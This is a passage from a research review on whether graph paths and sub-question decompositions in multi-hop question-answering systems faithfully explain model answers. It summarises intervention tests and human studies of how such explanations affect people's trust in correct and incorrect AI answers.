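Sub-questions made a large difference on MuSiQue and none on HotpotQA. Adding the graph to a system with sub-questions helped by 5.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but by about one point or less on the other two datasets.

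The first row shows that GPT-4o-mini could answer more than half of the HotpotQA questions from memory, so it might give the right answer alongside a correct displayed path without having used that path.

In *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, Li and Du (2023) extracted a graph from the documents and put it in GPT-3.5's prompt beside the full text. Exact match rose from 59% to 64% on HotpotQA and from 43% to 49% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. But with a graph that listed every pair of entities and no relations, exact match still rose to 62% and 46%. At least half of the improvement therefore didn't require the relations that make the graph a readable explanation.

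Sometimes a language model predicts a path that doesn't exist. In *KG-TRACES* (2025), a model proposes paths of relations for the system to follow through a knowledge graph. For 188 of 1,628 WebQSP questions (11.5%), none of its top three paths existed in the graph. The system labels each step of its written reasoning as coming from the graph or from the model's own inference. If the labels are right, readers can see which steps to treat with more caution.

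### Does changing the path change the answer?

The accuracy figures for StepChain GraphRAG and HiGraAgent can't show whether the retrieved path determines the answer. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can disrupt later searches and that they haven't measured this effect. But other researchers have altered the paths in related systems.

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 4,028 multiple-choice questions about facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each question comes with several versions of the same graph, while its wording and four options stay the same. One example asks which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. In the intact graph, a path leads from Paris through France to the euro. Another version removes a necessary link, so the correct choice is "insufficient information". A third replaces the euro with the French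 franc, and the model should choose the franc if it follows the graph.

A system that consulted the graph for every question chose the right answer 60.9% of the time with the intact graph. With the swapped answer, it followed the graph only 42.4% of the time. With the cut path, it identified the information as insufficient 54.6% of the time, so in many of the other cases it gave an answer the path no longer supported. RAPTOR, which organises text into a hierarchy of summaries, had similar scores of 62.2%, 40.5% and 52.6%.

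A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the graph. The models also made many mistakes with the intact graph, and rejecting a claim that France uses the franc could be sensible. On the other hand, about 99% of the cut graphs contained "Unknown entity", which may have made the missing link easier to notice.

Making a model rely more on the graph can also make it more likely to answer from an incomplete chain of facts. Pham and colleagues trained a small network to highlight the facts most relevant to the question. This raised accuracy by 7.6 points when the answer had been swapped, but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% when the path was cut, because the remaining facts were still relevant and the model answered from them more often. Adding a separate check for whether the facts were sufficient raised accuracy on cut paths to 67.9%, but the system then refused to answer some questions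 it could have answered.

*When to Trust* (2026) uses a similar intervention while answering questions. The system simulates faults in the retrieved paths, collects the alternative answers, and chooses a final answer partly by how stable it is.

The clearest evidence that access to the original text lets a model bypass its route comes from outside question answering. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) describes a two-turn method in which Qwen3.5-27B first summarises a text as a graph of possible causes and effects, then judges whether a hypothesis follows. The researchers replaced the graph with an altered one before the second turn. When the model received only the graph and the hypothesis, its answer changed to match the new graph in 90.1% of cases. When it also received the original text, this fell to 28.1%. As a control, the researchers changed only the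 order of the graph's entries, and few answers changed (1.0% and 3.1%).

If multi-hop systems behave the same way, designers could make the route matter more by withholding the documents from the final step. A model that receives only "Flinders University, founded in, 1966" has little to use besides that triple and what it learned in training. But if the graph lacks a fact, the model can't get it from the documents.

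A researcher could run the same kind of test on StepChain GraphRAG and HiGraAgent by replacing Flinders with Columbia in the retrieved path, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes to Columbia's founding year. An invented university and date would be better, because the model couldn't supply that answer from memory.

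## Do sub-questions help people understand and predict a model?

Researchers have also run experiments on people to test whether a retrieved path or a set of sub-questions helps the reader, because replacing a name in a path can show only whether the model uses that path.

### Finding the right reasoning chain

Li and colleagues tested the sub-questions from the module they had added to DFGN. They recruited 16 graduate students and picked eight bridge questions from HotpotQA. For each question, they wrote the correct two-hop chain by hand, then made three wrong chains by swapping in other names from the text. For example, when the question was when Willem van Oldenbarnevelt's father died, the correct chain ran from Willem to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt to 1619, and one wrong chain ran through Gunterstein, a name from the same paragraph.

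Every volunteer saw the question, the final answer and the four chains. Half also saw the supporting facts, and the other half saw the generated sub-questions.

| Extra information | Correct chain chosen | Average time for all eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts | 65.63% | 981 seconds |
| Generated sub-questions | 85.94% | 543 seconds |

Each group made 64 choices, so these percentages correspond to 42 and 55 correct ones. Li and colleagues conclude that their module improves interpretability.

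But the sub-questions nearly gave the solution away. In the Oldenbarnevelt example, the second sub-question asks what year Johan van Oldenbarnevelt died, and only one of the four chains has Johan in the middle. The other group had to find his name in a passage full of titles and dates. The result shows that sub-questions are a useful, quick summary of the intended route, but it doesn't show that the volunteers understood the model. The researchers wrote the correct chains themselves, and DFGN computes its answer without the sub-questions, so the volunteers would have scored the same even if DFGN had found 1619 by a shortcut.

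The study was also small, and the paper reports no significance test. No group saw only the answer and chains, so it's unclear how much either aid helped. In the published screenshots, both groups have the same first three questions but a different fourth, so the groups may have seen the questions in a different order or seen different questions. The final answers in those screenshots are all correct, so they don't test whether sub-questions help people notice mistakes. The supporting facts were passages of text, not DFGN's masks or paths, so the study didn't compare sub-questions with a graph explanation.

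### Predicting whether the model is right

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) gave people a harder task in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. They trained the language model T5 to answer HotpotQA questions directly from the two paragraphs needed for each. In separate runs, they asked the same model two sub-questions per question, though they had not trained it on any sub-questions. For example, T5 answered that Randal Malone was born "107 mi southwest" of Louisville. Its answers to the sub-questions were that he was born in Owensboro, Kentucky, and that Owensboro is 107 miles from Louisville.

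These sub-answers contain some information about the model's reliability. T5 got 85.09% of the sub-questions right when it had answered the full question correctly, compared with 64.41% when it had answered the full question wrongly.

For the human study, Xie and colleagues chose 50 questions that T5 had answered correctly and 50 it had answered wrongly. Fifty people judged whether the model was right on each one. Each person saw 20 questions in each of five conditions, and the researchers rotated the questions so that every question appeared in every condition.

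| What people saw with the question | Accuracy of their judgements |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 58.17% |
| The answer and the sub-questions | 56.57% |
| The answer, the sub-questions and the sub-answers | 63.50% |
| The sub-questions and the sub-answers | 53.07% |
| The paragraphs, the sub-questions and the sub-answers | 57.00% |

Adding the sub-questions and sub-answers improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant 5.3 points. The sub-questions alone didn't help, so people were learning from how the model had answered them. Based on the other published scores, the gain seems to have come from catching mistakes. People accepted about 82% of the right answers with or without the additions, but they caught about 45% of the wrong answers with them, compared with about 33% without.

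The condition without the final answer tests prediction most directly, because people had to foresee whether the model would succeed. They did little better than chance. When they could see the final answer, they may have just checked whether it agreed with the sub-answers.

The sub-questions in this experiment were unusually good because another research group had generated several sets for each question and filtered out the bad ones. Xie and colleagues then showed 30 new people sub-questions that three automatic decomposers had produced for 60 of the same questions. The values in the last column are approximate and derived from the published scores.

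| Source of the sub-questions | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered set, from the first experiment | 63.50% | 82% | 45% |
| ModularQA | 58.33% | 69% | 47% |
| DecompRC | 57.67% | 65% | 51% |
| ONUS | 53.11% | 54% | 52% |

ModularQA and DecompRC did about as well as the answer alone had in the first experiment, and ONUS did worse. The comparison across experiments is loose because the people and some of the questions differed, but the pattern suggests that poor sub-questions do harm mainly by making people doubt correct answers. For a question about the French name for a war, ONUS asked for the French name before asking which war it was. A model can fail a sub-question like that even when it can answer the full question.

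People's opinions of the sub-questions were a poor guide to their usefulness. Another 30 people ranked DecompRC's sub-questions last for grammar 63.7% of the time and ONUS's last 22.8% of the time, yet DecompRC's led to significantly better judgements.

### Why a useful explanation can still be unfaithful

A reader can confirm a system's printed steps without learning anything about the system, but must know some of its weaknesses to predict whether it will be right. If the system answers "Columbia" when asked where Gebbie works, the reader has a reason to doubt its final answer, even if the sub-questions are sensible.

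T5 answered the sub-questions in separate runs from the main question, so a wrong sub-answer can predict a wrong final answer but doesn't cause it. Xie and colleagues treat successful prediction as a sign of faithfulness, but their design can't establish faithfulness. Counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the effect of an edit, would be a stricter test.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested more directly whether people can tell which steps a model used. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later sentence when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

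In one example, the later sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres. An earlier sentence had already given that length, but the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The problem also gave the length, so the model could still find it there after the earlier sentence that gave it was deleted.

Easy problems may also make the test unusually hard, because the responses are less likely to contain a decisive step for readers to find. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that fewer responses to easy maths problems than to hard ones contained a step with a lasting effect on the outcome. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, most responses had no such step.

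### Do visible steps help people catch wrong answers?

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest recent experiment to question decomposition. In it, 233 people checked ten factual claims with help from an AI system. The system split each claim into three smaller ones, looked up documents, and gave a verdict on each smaller claim and on the claim as a whole. Its overall verdict was right for seven of the ten claims. One group saw only the overall verdict, and another also saw the smaller claims and the system's verdicts on them. A third group checked each smaller claim themselves before seeing any of the system's verdicts.

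Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry to 25 people in each of five conditions. DeepSeek-R1 was right on half of the problems each person saw. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to maths and reading-comprehension questions. All the students saw the model's reasoning, and some saw it with the facts taken from the question highlighted.

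The table shows people's judgements without the added material before each arrow and with it after. The figures for He and colleagues are averages of their results for individual claims.

| Study | Added material | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Sub-questions and sub-answers | 83% → 82% | 33% → 45% |
| He and colleagues | Smaller claims and verdicts | 86% → 86% | 34% → 24% |
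| He and colleagues | The same, after people checked each smaller claim | 86% → 80% | 34% → 34% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full reasoning | 60% → 75% | 46% → 46% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against the answer | 60% → 68% | 46% → 53% |
| *HoT* | Highlighted facts | 79% → 84% | 72% → 55% |

Showing the steps made people worse at catching the fact-checking system's mistakes, even though at least one of the displayed verdicts was wrong each time. This effect disappeared when people checked the smaller claims first, but they then rejected more of the correct verdicts. The experiment included only three wrong verdicts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues say that showing the steps significantly increased agreement with the system, from 80% to 83%, but their table of pairwise tests doesn't list that difference as significant.

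In Palod and colleagues' table, the full reasoning increased people's acceptance of right answers and barely changed their acceptance of wrong ones. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that reasoning texts increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. An explanation that argued only for the answer did increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People rated that explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

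Highlights improved people's judgements by 5.7 points when the model was right but worsened them by 17.4 points when it was wrong. By these figures, highlights would improve judgements overall only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. People also decided about a quarter faster with highlights, which could mean the answers were easier to check or that people checked them less.

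Sub-answers may have helped in Xie and colleagues' study because they could contradict the final answer. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. If contradictions are what helped, the benefit may not carry over to a model that uses its sub-questions to reach its answer, because the last sub-answer to a bridge question is then usually the final answer and can't contradict it. A reader would have to check the steps against the documents to find a mistake.

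People often fail to notice when a step is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scenario, with reasoning that sometimes contained a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a planted contradiction, 39.4% of those with a planted omission and 15.5% of those with no planted flaw. Moral judgement differs from question answering, but a decomposition can also leave out a condition needed to identify the right entity.

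Trusting an AI less doesn't necessarily make people rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched an AI's claims about research papers to evidence. People said they trusted the AI less with this display than with the ordinary one, but how much they relied on it didn't change significantly.

### What a fair comparison would need

One study appears to favour graphs. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check maths solutions in one of four formats. Students who saw the steps as an interactive graph judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text. The graph group also found the faulty step more often (85.2% against 66.1%).

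However, the graph was a diagram of written steps, not an explanation of a graph network. It also had colour coding, a summary and playback controls, which the plain text lacked. Interactive text with similar features scored 80.6%, which wasn't significantly different from the graph's score. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. The results for finding the faulty step are therefore more convincing.

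None of these experiments compares a graph network's explanations with sub-questions. The ratings of MHGRN's paths come closest to testing graph explanations on people, but they measured whether the paths seemed sensible, not whether they helped anyone judge an answer.

A convincing study could use questions on which a graph-based model and a decomposition-based model give the same answer, with half of the answers right and half wrong, so that the two models are equally accurate. Each participant would see a third of the questions with a graph explanation, a third with sub-questions and sub-answers, and a third with only the answer. The researchers would rotate the questions between conditions. The graph explanation could be the edges that GraphMask keeps, written out at about the same length as the sub-questions.

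Participants would first judge whether each answer is right, with separate scores for right and wrong answers. They would then predict what the model will answer after an edit, such as moving Gebbie from Flinders to Columbia. The two models might respond differently to the edit, so participants who see only the answer would need to predict both models' responses. The researchers would also have to test each explanation's faithfulness separately by intervening in the model.
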